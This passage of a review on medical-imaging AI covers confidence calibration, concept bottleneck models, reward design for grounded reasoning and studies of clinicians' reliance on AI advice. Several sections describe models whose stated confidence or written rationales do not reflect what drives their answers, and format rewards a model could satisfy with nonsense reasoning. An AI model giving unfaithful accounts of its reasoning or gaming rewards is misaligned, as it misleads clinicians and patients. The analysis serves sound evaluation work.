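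MedGemma-4B, which was trained on medical images, has the same problem. In Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues' *Just how sure are you?* (2026), it answered 70.5% of questions correctly on OmniMedVQA, 45.5% on PMC-VQA and 23.8% on the very difficult MedXpertQA. Its ECE rose from 0.146 to 0.445 and then 0.656. If the model was overconfident throughout, as these figures suggest, its average stated confidence was about 85%, 90% and 89%, and so changed little as its accuracy fell.

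Training for accuracy can make stated confidence less informative. Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B. Accuracy on SLAKE rose by about 20 points for both models, but the AUROC of their stated confidence, already low at 0.58 and 0.62, fell to 0.54 and 0.51, and most of the stated percentages were near the maximum.

The models' internal numbers predicted whether an answer was right far better than their stated percentages did. Xie and colleagues trained small classifiers, together called DualRead, to make this prediction from the numbers just before and just after an answer. On SLAKE, DualRead reached an AUROC of 0.95 for both models. The stated percentages were therefore a poor report of information inside the model, which makes them similar to an unfaithful rationale. The comparison somewhat favors DualRead, which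 learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong and may pick up information that the model itself doesn't use.

Commercial models have been catching up with radiologists faster in accuracy than in judging when they are likely to be wrong. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 imaging cases by a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct answer earned points in proportion to its confidence, a wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero, so guessing raised the expected score only when a model was more likely right than wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, with 758, although Gemini 3 Pro had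 the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Open-weight and specialised medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

Radiologists can also be overconfident. In an Israeli study covered by Gueta (2026) in ynet's *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success*, professionals were very confident but correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays.

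There is much less evidence on written reports. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, from the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, evaluates calibrated confidence among other capabilities, but Xie and colleagues still list report generation as an open problem. One difficulty is that a report makes many claims. If it contains ten statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole report is right is only about 60%. A single percentage for the report wouldn't show the doctor which statement to check, so each statement needs its own. Even then, the percentages wouldn't cover findings that the report omits.

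### The claim that larger models make more confident errors

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used no images in their study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. Its results support a narrower conclusion than Yesil's December 2026 news summary, *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*. Yesil wrote that larger models, longer context and more computation improve average accuracy but raise the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence.

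Wind and colleagues gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions that described any imaging findings in words. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could seriously harm a patient and which contradicted a short written summary of the evidence. The researchers measured confidence by agreement across repeated runs. The last column below counts wrong, clinically risky answers with a confidence of at least 80%.

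| What the models received | Accuracy | Answers that contradicted the evidence | Confident risky errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| Standard retrieval from Radiopaedia | 76.0% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step "agentic" retrieval | 78.1% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

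Longer context therefore lowered both kinds of error slightly. The result closest to the headline claim is the change from standard to agentic retrieval, where accuracy rose by 2 points and confident risky errors rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. However, the 8.0% rate is no higher than with the question alone, and contradictions fell. The clinician wrote the evidence knowing the correct answers, so the results with it show the most that good information could achieve.

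Wind and colleagues find that more accurate models were more confident when wrong, by 0.4 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. Those models also gave fewer wrong answers, so they could still make fewer confident errors in total. Wind and colleagues call their analysis of model size descriptive because the models also differ in training data and design, and they don't conclude that larger models make more confident errors.

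A hospital should worry more that confidence differed so little between dangerous errors and other answers. With the question alone, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong ones. The high-risk labels are uncertain, as a second radiologist agreed with only 59.8% of them. Wind and colleagues also warn against applying their error rates to models that read scans, which can misread the image as well as reason badly about it.

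### Confidence in an outline

A segmentation model usually computes a probability for every pixel and draws the outline where it crosses 50%. Measuring calibration over all those pixels can be very flattering. Imagine a slice of 10,000 pixels in which 9,800 are plainly healthy tissue, and the model labels them all correctly with 99.9% confidence. Along the edge of the lesion are 200 harder pixels, where its confidence is 90% but only 60% of its labels are right. The ECE is

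$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.007$$

which looks almost perfect, although the model is badly overconfident in the only area where the outline was in doubt. Measured on the edge pixels alone, the error is 0.30. Training for a high Dice score can add to the problem, because the score tends to favour probabilities near 0 or 1 over hedged ones.

Doctors more often want to know whether a marked region is a lesion. To check a model's confidence on this question, researchers take all the regions it marks as lesions with, say, 80% confidence and see whether about 80% are real. They have to decide how much a marked region must overlap a real lesion to count as a match, and a stricter rule will make the same model look more overconfident. The calculation leaves out lesions the model missed, so a model could miss half of all tumours and still be perfectly calibrated on the regions it marked.

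The probability that a lesion is present can't be calculated from pixel probabilities alone, because it also depends on whether the pixels' errors are related. If 200 neighbouring pixels each had a 70% chance of being tumour and their errors were independent, at least one would almost certainly be tumour. But the whole patch may depend on a single uncertainty, such as whether it is tumour or scar, in which case there is a 30% chance that none of it is tumour.

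Bassi and colleagues' model found most tumours but outlined them roughly, so high confidence that a tumour exists is little indication that its measured size is accurate. A map of internal evidence also cannot replace tested probabilities. Liu and colleagues' evidence maps made a model appear to rely on images, but the model failed without text.

### Rescaling, answer sets and referral

The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which shrinks the model's confidence by a fixed rule. With $\ell$ as the log-odds of the original confidence, the new one is

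$$p' = \sigma(\ell / T), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Developers choose the temperature $T$ on labelled cases that they kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the three confidence levels in the worked example fall from 95%, 80% and 60% to 81%, 67% and 55%. The true accuracies were 80%, 70% and 60%, so the ECE drops from 0.12 to 0.02.

Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve their ranking. The AUROC is still 0.59, and a confident mistake still ranks above a hesitant correct answer. Byun and colleagues found the same with Platt scaling, a similar method that also adds a constant. For the mid-sized models' stated confidence, it cut the ECE from 0.24 to 0.04 on closed questions and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones, but left the AUROC unchanged. The remaining error was about 0.10 when measured with bins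 of equal size, which is fairer when most stated confidence is near 100%.

Getting a model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones requires new information. Byun and colleagues added signals of whether an answer was grounded in the image, such as how much the output changes when the image is altered, and raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points. Senoglu and colleagues retrained the model. They showed MedGemma-4B each question with the real image and with a black one, and with the original wrong options and with substitutes. If accuracy fell when the image was blacked out, the training lowered confidence by the same amount. On OmniMedVQA, which supplied the training questions, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. On PMC-VQA it reached 0.64. On MedXpertQA the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but the AUROC was 0.51, so the model had learned to be less confident in general without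 learning which of its answers were wrong.

Conformal prediction gives a real guarantee, but about a set of answers and not a single one. The developer takes $n$ labelled cases and records for each the score $1 - p(\text{correct answer})$. The cut-off $q$ is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ when they are sorted from low to high, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate. For a new scan $x$, the system returns every answer that passes:

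$$C(x) = \{a : 1 - p(a \mid x) \le q\}, \qquad P(\text{correct answer} \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th score. If $q$ is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. For example, if the model gives pneumonia 0.50, effusion 0.35 and collapsed lung 0.15, the set contains pneumonia and effusion. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the sets will then be large.

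The coverage guarantee requires new patients to come from the same mix as the labelled cases, and it is an average over all new patients. Where 5% of patients have an effusion, a system that always returned the single answer "No" would cover 95% of cases and meet a 90% target, while missing every effusion. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for patients with the disease, if they have enough such patients.

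A hospital can also let the model answer only above some confidence level and refer the rest to a clinician. In the worked example, keeping the 60 answers at 95% confidence and referring the other 40 lowers the error rate among the model's own answers from 25% to 20%. Referring 40% of the cases helps so little because the AUROC is low. On RadLE 2.0, several models would have scored much better if they had answered "I don't know" more often. But the only assurance a referral rule gives is the error rate that the hospital has measured on similar patients. The rule may also favor answers that depend less on the marked finding, since in Lotfinia and colleagues' tests the most confident answers were the least likely to change when that finding was covered.

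### Why the numbers change at the next hospital

Suppose a model detects 90% of effusions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of patients without one (its specificity). In a test set of 1,000 patients, half of them with an effusion, it returns 450 true positives and 50 false positives, so a "Yes" is right 90% of the time.

Now a hospital uses the same model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have an effusion. The model finds 45 of them, but it also returns "Yes" for 95 of the 950 others. Only 45 of the 140 positive results are right, or 32%. If the model attaches "90%" to every "Yes", that figure is far too high in the hospital, even though it was correct in the test.

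The usual summary measures can miss this drop in the reliability of positive results. The model is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients in both places, because its negative results have become more reliable (855 of 860 are right) as its positive ones have become less so. If it gave 90% confidence for every answer, its ECE over all answers would be zero at both prevalences. Hospitals therefore need separate calibration figures for positive and negative answers.

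When only the prevalence differs, the correction is easy. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. If prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, those odds are divided by 19, which gives 9 to 19, or 32%. But sensitivity and specificity usually change as well, because the next hospital has different scanners and perhaps fainter effusions, and no formula corrects for that without local data. DualRead's AUROC, for example, was 0.95 on SLAKE but averaged only 0.67 for Qwen and 0.65 for MedGemma across six question sets that it hadn't trained on.

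### Good calibration with a false reason

Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's own patients can give false reasons. For the invented model that detects effusions from chest drains, suppose 90 of every 100 patients with a drain have an effusion, as do 5 of every 100 patients without a drain. The model answers "Yes, 90%" when it detects a drain and "No, 95%" otherwise, and both figures match how often it is right. Its rationales mention only the costophrenic angle, so they are unfaithful in every case. No calibration measure can detect this, because calibration depends only on confidence and correctness. Changing the rationales would not change the ECE or the Brier score.

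While drains and effusions keep occurring together at the same rate, a defender of the validation view could argue that the doctor has a correct probability and doesn't need the reason. If surgeons start leaving drains in longer, so that only 30 of 100 patients with a drain still have fluid, "Yes, 90%" will be right 30% of the time. The hospital could discover this from its results only after some wrong diagnoses, whereas a rationale that mentioned the drain would have revealed the risk in advance. Even before such a change, the model answers "No, 95%" for every untreated effusion.

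Beyond calibration, Xie and colleagues' counterfactual test checks whether confidence falls when a change of image leads the model to a wrong answer. They keep the question but swap in a real image with a different correct answer, and look only at cases where the model was right before the swap and wrong after it. The score is the share of these cases in which confidence was higher for the original image, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that confidence fell as often as it rose. After reinforcement learning, stated confidence scored 0.52 for Qwen and 0.50 for MedGemma on SLAKE. DualRead scored 0.78 and 0.82.

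The drain-detecting model would score 0.5, since it is as confident about a drain without fluid as about one with fluid. From that score, its developers could tell that something was wrong, but not that the drain was the cause. The score would be the same if the model's rationales had mentioned the drain. Xie and colleagues say that their measure doesn't test whether a rationale is faithful. To test that, researchers still have to edit the drain, the angle or the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

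## Models built to reach the diagnosis through the explanation

Developers can try to make an explanation faithful by building a model that must use it to reach the diagnosis. Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models after the fact leads to such designs, and concept bottleneck models are the best-studied example. Training vision-language models to reason through marked regions of a scan has a similar aim, but the model can still base its answer on the rest of the scan.

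### Findings first, then the diagnosis

A concept bottleneck model splits the diagnosis into two functions:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The first function, $g$, takes the scan $x$ and scores each of a list of named findings, which researchers call concepts. The second, $f$, computes the diagnosis $\hat{y}$ from those scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Radiologists had graded each knee for osteoarthritis and recorded ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The model predicted the ten findings from the X-ray, then used them to predict the grade, from 0 to 3. Its typical error (root mean square error) was 0.418 when the grading step was trained on the model's predicted findings and 0.435 when it was trained on the radiologists' findings. An ordinary network that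 went straight from X-ray to grade had an error of 0.441. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

Knee arthritis suits bottleneck models because radiologists grade it from these same findings. Koh and colleagues also tested bottleneck models that identified bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. These models got 20% to 24% of the photographs wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

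A clinician can also correct a finding. If the model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, the radiologist can set "bone spur" to absent, and $f$ recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with the values on record, mostly from a single radiologist. Replacing two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No clinician took part, and a real one would sometimes change a finding that was already right.

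The effect of a correction depends on how $g$ and $f$ were trained. In one version, they were trained together with very little weight on getting the findings right. Supplying the true findings then made the grade slightly less accurate, so $f$ must have been using other information in the scores.

A multi-task model looks similar but has no such link, because it predicts the findings and the grade in parallel from the same image. It was about as accurate (0.425), but changing one of its predicted findings does not change the grade.

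### What a score can hide

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is that a concept's score can contain information about something other than that concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model scores "blunted costophrenic angle" at 0.97 when the patient also has a chest drain and at 0.91 otherwise. A doctor would read both scores as "present", but $f$ could learn to diagnose an effusion only above 0.95. The diagnosis would then depend on the drain, even though the score is labelled "blunted angle".

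Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily leakage happens. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained $g$ to detect fours and fives in the rest. The correct label was always "no", so the true findings could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet $f$ did so with 69% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. $g$'s scores varied with how closely each image resembled a four or a five, and $f$ used that variation. $g$ had finished training before $f$ began, so training the two separately doesn't by itself prevent leakage.

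Checking whether the findings are correct doesn't reveal the problem either. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models on computer-generated shapes. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model stayed as accurate as a second stage fitted to the true concepts, while the other fell 67 points below that level.

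They measure leakage into finding $i$ as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I$ is the information that the predicted score $\hat{c}_i$ or the true finding $c_i$ gives about the diagnosis $y$, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the diagnosis beforehand. If knowing the true state of the angle removes 30% of the uncertainty about an effusion and the model's score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. Among models for skin lesions, this measure correlated only moderately (0.49) with the accuracy lost when true findings replaced the predicted ones.

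*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which developers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so any accuracy above chance comes from leakage. On general-purpose images, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while a "label-free" model, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

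### Yes-or-no findings and their price

The simplest fix is to round every score to 0 or 1 and to train $f$ only on the true findings. Scores of 0.97 and 0.91 both become 1, and $f$ cannot learn a hidden code. Parisini and colleagues say that, by construction, these "hard" models cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe an image in surprising detail. The two positions are compatible, since rounding removes the extra information in each score but the developer still has to choose meaningful findings.

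The accuracy lost depends on how much of the information needed for the diagnosis the named findings capture. A classifier given the true values of 18 visible features of a skin lesion could tell benign from malignant 99.9% of the time, and 84.0% of the time when a significant fraction of the features was removed. A hard model is unlikely to do better than a classifier given the true values of the same features, since it has to predict the findings first.

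Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers this drawback too serious because real lists of findings are nearly always incomplete. On a bird task with only 22 named attributes, a non-leaky model identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed scores reached 73.3% and predicted the named attributes about as well. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra information stays separate from the named concepts, and encourages this separation by also training the model to be accurate when all its concepts are set to their true values. The leaky model trained this way relied most on nearly the same attributes as the non-leaky one.

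That is less reassuring for a hospital, because one of the 500 unnamed scores could be tracking a chest drain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sees them as a problem with neural networks in general.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, raise another difficulty. A busy radiologist corrects only one or two findings, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's training prepares the model for having all of them corrected. In their tests on bird photographs, 91.2% of the sampled sequences of corrections at some point raised the model's average loss above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that make the prediction worse lowered this to 51.4%. The harm was small on average, and accuracy stayed at about 78%, but a doctor would reasonably expect a true correction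 never to make the prediction worse.

### Results on medical scans

Recent work on chest X-rays shows that a bottleneck need not reduce accuracy there, at least against a modest opponent. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 40,083 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with 11 findings and six possible labels. A radiologist specified which diseases can produce which findings. The model then computes the chance of finding $k$, given a set of diseases, as

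$$P(c_k = 1 \mid y) = 1 - (1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j:\,y_j=1}(1-\eta_{jk})$$

where $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link from disease $j$ to the finding and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears without any of the diseases. Suppose an effusion produces a finding with strength 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The finding then appears in 81% of patients with an effusion and no other disease, and in 5% of patients without disease. If one patient in ten has an effusion and the others are healthy, Bayes' rule turns the finding into a 64% chance of effusion.

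This model had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.683 for an ordinary classifier with the same kind of image network. That network, InceptionV3, is an old general-purpose design, so a stronger classifier might close the gap. The second stage also receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no findings, so leakage is possible. The finding most strongly linked to effusion is "pleural disease", which is barely more specific than the diagnosis and gives a radiologist little to check.

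Even a model with a real bottleneck can display an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the diagnosis. The earlier model that Rafferty and colleagues used for comparison lists the two highest-scoring findings as its explanation, whether or not they influenced the diagnosis. Their new model instead ranks findings by how much each contributed.

Erasing findings from a trained model gives a rough check on whether the diagnosis needs them. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reports that setting every concept score above 0.1 to zero lowered the AUROC from 0.867 to 0.702. The drop shows that the diagnosis uses those scores, but 0.702 is still well above chance, so the remaining scores, which a doctor would read as "absent", may also carry information about the disease.

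None of these tests shows what in the image the findings are based on. In the drain example, $g$ might score "blunted angle" as present because it has detected the drain, and rounding the score to 1 would not remove that dependence. Training a model on named findings can reduce its reliance on such shortcuts. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training and then switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of the photographs wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. The bottleneck models did better because each attribute had appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts.

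Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to make this step visible. Their system uses an image generator to redraw the original with more or less of a given finding, and the differences between the two versions show where the model locates that finding. In examples from skin images and chest X-rays, the marked areas were more precise than those of older methods. But the findings were often wrong. The average F1 score, which drops with missed findings and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect model, was 63% on skin images and 39% on chest X-rays. Errors in the findings can make the diagnosis wrong even when the explanation faithfully reflects how the model reached it.

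Developers can also use the bottleneck to look for shortcuts. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) switch concepts on and off in medical imaging models to separate those that should affect the diagnosis from spurious ones, then fine-tune the model on altered examples. This could expose the invented effusion model's reliance on the chest drain if "chest drain" were on the list of concepts. Otherwise, the drain could affect the diagnosis only through another concept, which would make the shortcut harder to spot.

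### Reasoning through marked regions

Vision-language models don't have a fixed list of findings, so developers train them to write down the steps leading to a diagnosis instead. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *S-Chain*, the largest expert-made dataset for this purpose, with 12,000 brain MRI slices. Three doctors marked the relevant regions with boxes, described any shrinkage, graded it on standard scales, and labeled each slice as no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. The whole dataset, including translations into 15 other languages, took about 2,100 hours of expert work.

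The researchers trained open-weight models to generate the four steps in that order and compared them with versions of the same models trained to give only the label.

| Model | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, all four steps |
|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| MedGemma | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5% | 53.4% |

The medical models also scored about 4 to 5 points higher with the experts' steps than with steps written by GPT-4.1. But the 1,542 test slices came from only nine patients, and slices of the same brain are similar, so the gains are much less certain than they would be with 1,542 unrelated images.

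Most of the paper's measures compare a model's steps with the experts' steps. For instance, ExGra-Med's boxes had an average IoU of 25% with the doctors' boxes. But Le-Duc and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers depend on its steps. When they gave ExGra-Med the correct boxes and descriptions at test time, its accuracy rose to 99%. With its own steps, the model had gotten nearly four in ten cases wrong, so the description must have decided the answer in those cases.

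This is good evidence that the answer can follow the text. It doesn't show what happens when the text is false, because the researchers supplied only correct descriptions. Bhowal and Mahanta's CoT-Mediate would test that, for example by changing "shrinkage" to "no shrinkage".

The evidence that the model relies on the boxes is weaker. Supplying the correct boxes alone raised accuracy by only about 2 points, even though the model's own boxes were poor. Drawing the regions on the image worked better than giving their coordinates as text (73% against 62%), which suggests that the model made little use of the coordinates.

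Le-Duc and colleagues also retrained the model with boxes taken from other images, and accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4%. Without boxes, it fell to 44.4%, below the accuracy of the model trained only on the label. Wrong boxes were therefore better than none, which suggests that the location of the box is not all that matters. Both experiments changed the training data, so neither shows whether a trained model bases its answer on the box it has just drawn.

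### What the rewards pay for

Reinforcement learning is another way to encourage grounded reasoning. The model generates several responses to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To discourage invented descriptions, developers have rewarded the reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

The weakest reward checks the format. *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation* (2026) gives 1 point if the reasoning and the answer appear in the required places and 0 if they don't. A separate reward checks whether the predicted label exactly matches the correct one, so a model could earn full marks for a correct label in the right format even if its reasoning is nonsense. *MedReasoner* (2025) has a similar format reward and acknowledges that it doesn't assess the quality of the reasoning.

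Box rewards score the model on location. *MedReasoner* rewards overlap with the expert's box and correct placement of key points. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) adapts the overlap required for a reward to the model's performance. With a fixed threshold, a model's attempts early in training may all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

*MedMO* (2026) subtracts points for missed and extra boxes. But when a scan has no reference boxes, the box reward is 0.5 whatever the model draws, so it gives the model no reason to leave a healthy scan unmarked.

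*A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) comes closest to rewarding the content of the reasoning. Its training rewards a response for covering the expected medical concepts, as well as for format and box overlap. This makes omissions less likely, but a model can mention every expected concept and still reach its answer without using them.

All these rewards compare the output with a reference, and none depends on whether the answer would change if the reasoning did. A causal reward could: during training, a program would alter one finding in the rationale, much as Verghese and colleagues alter concepts, and reward the model for changing its answer accordingly. The model would also need a reward for describing the scan correctly, or it might learn to follow any text it receives.

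### Guaranteed and encouraged

Only a hard bottleneck, which computes the diagnosis from yes-or-no findings alone, guarantees that the named findings determine the diagnosis. Anyone with the list of findings and the function $f$ can recalculate the answer. If the model uses probabilities instead, the diagnosis still depends only on the named scores, but those scores may contain information that their names don't describe. If the model also has unnamed scores, the diagnosis can depend on information outside the named ones, and training can encourage the model to use the named scores but can't guarantee that it will.

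Vision-language models such as those trained on S-Chain can likewise take the diagnosis straight from the image, so training makes it more likely that the answer follows the steps but can't ensure it. A developer could prevent the model from using the image directly by hiding the scan once the model has written its findings and having it answer from the text alone. The model would then lose any information the text left out, as hard bottlenecks already do when their list is incomplete.

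Hiding the scan would still not show whether the findings came from the right part of it. Occlusion methods such as MedFocus could help test this, for example by covering the costophrenic angle and checking whether the score for "blunted angle" falls.

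## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

On the checking view, an explanation should help doctors accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Average accuracy can't show whether it does. Suppose a model is right in a share $a$ of cases. Compared with working alone, doctors gain $G$ points of accuracy when its advice is right and lose $L$ points when it is wrong, so the overall change is

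$$\Delta = a\,G - (1-a)\,L$$

An explanation that helps doctors check the model's advice raises $G$ and lowers $L$, while one that only persuades them to follow it raises both. Average accuracy will still improve in the second case if the model is right often enough.

### A heat map that gave the fault away

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, look at the chest X-rays, and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately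 biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each model.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have helped somewhat or not at all, but they clearly didn't recover the full loss.

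One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its maps made the fault visible. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the map for a patient without pneumonia highlights the collarbones and spine, where low bone density reveals age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

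This is awkward for the causal view, on which a faithful explanation should expose a shortcut. The map correctly marked the bones, but the clinician had to infer that the bones indicated age and that age was driving the prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues warned about this interpretability gap. A written explanation such as "high probability because the patient appears to be over 80" might have worked better, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only images. Their participants also weren't radiologists.

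Specialists may gain little from heat maps even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

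### Boxes that speed up agreement

In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with advice from a supposed AI tool. Radiologists had prepared the advice, making it correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. In half of the experimental conditions, the advice came with "local" explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious area, and in the other half it came with "global" explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

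| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Time on right advice | Time on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 s | 19.6 s |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes clearly improved physicians' diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, diagnoses were slightly worse with boxes, but the difference could easily be chance, partly because there were so few such cases. Boxes also made physicians bring their diagnosis into line with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong, which looks more like trusting the advice than checking it.

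A box is about the easiest kind of explanation to check, so the 23.6% is discouraging. But everyone in the experiment received advice with an explanation, so the comparison can't show whether a box is better than no explanation. Some of the X-rays were also probably hard enough that many physicians would have failed even without the advice.

Boxes worked better than examples for non-radiologists only when the tool displayed a high confidence level, and for radiologists only when it displayed a low one.

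### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors can also err by rejecting correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this with head CT scans in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version of this study published in *The Lancet Digital Health*.

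Fifty radiologists and 75 novices, who were other doctors or trainees, looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 cases. Each read every case three times in separate sessions, once without AI, once with a prediction alone, and once with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

Under-reliance on the AI was associated with high uncertainty and lowered performance more than following wrong advice did. Annotations reduced under-reliance, mainly in difficult cases with a bleed. When the advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With that increase, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. The odds ratio combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, and it excludes cases with wrong advice.

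The finding that under-reliance causes more errors also depends on how often the advice is right. For example, a reader who rejects 10% of right advice and follows 30% of wrong advice is three times as likely to err when the advice is wrong. But over 100 cases like these, where the advice is right 80% of the time, that reader would make 8 mistakes by rejecting right advice and 6 by following wrong advice. If the model were right 95% of the time, the reader would make 9.5 mistakes of the first kind and 1.5 of the second. As models improve, under-reliance will tend to cause a larger share of the remaining errors, even if doctors behave no differently.

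The same pattern appears in other specialties. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. Participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on average, and ignoring good advice was both more common and more damaging than accepting bad advice.

These results favour persuasive explanations to some extent. If doctors reject too much good advice, an annotation that makes them more willing to agree will help on average, even if it doesn't help them recognise errors.

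### Written reasons for right and wrong answers

A language model can write a persuasive reason for almost any diagnosis. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how such explanations affected 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians.

Members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Depending on their group, they saw an image classifier's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V. Because GPT-4V was explaining another model's prediction, nothing ensured that its text reflected how the classifier had reached that prediction.

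| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

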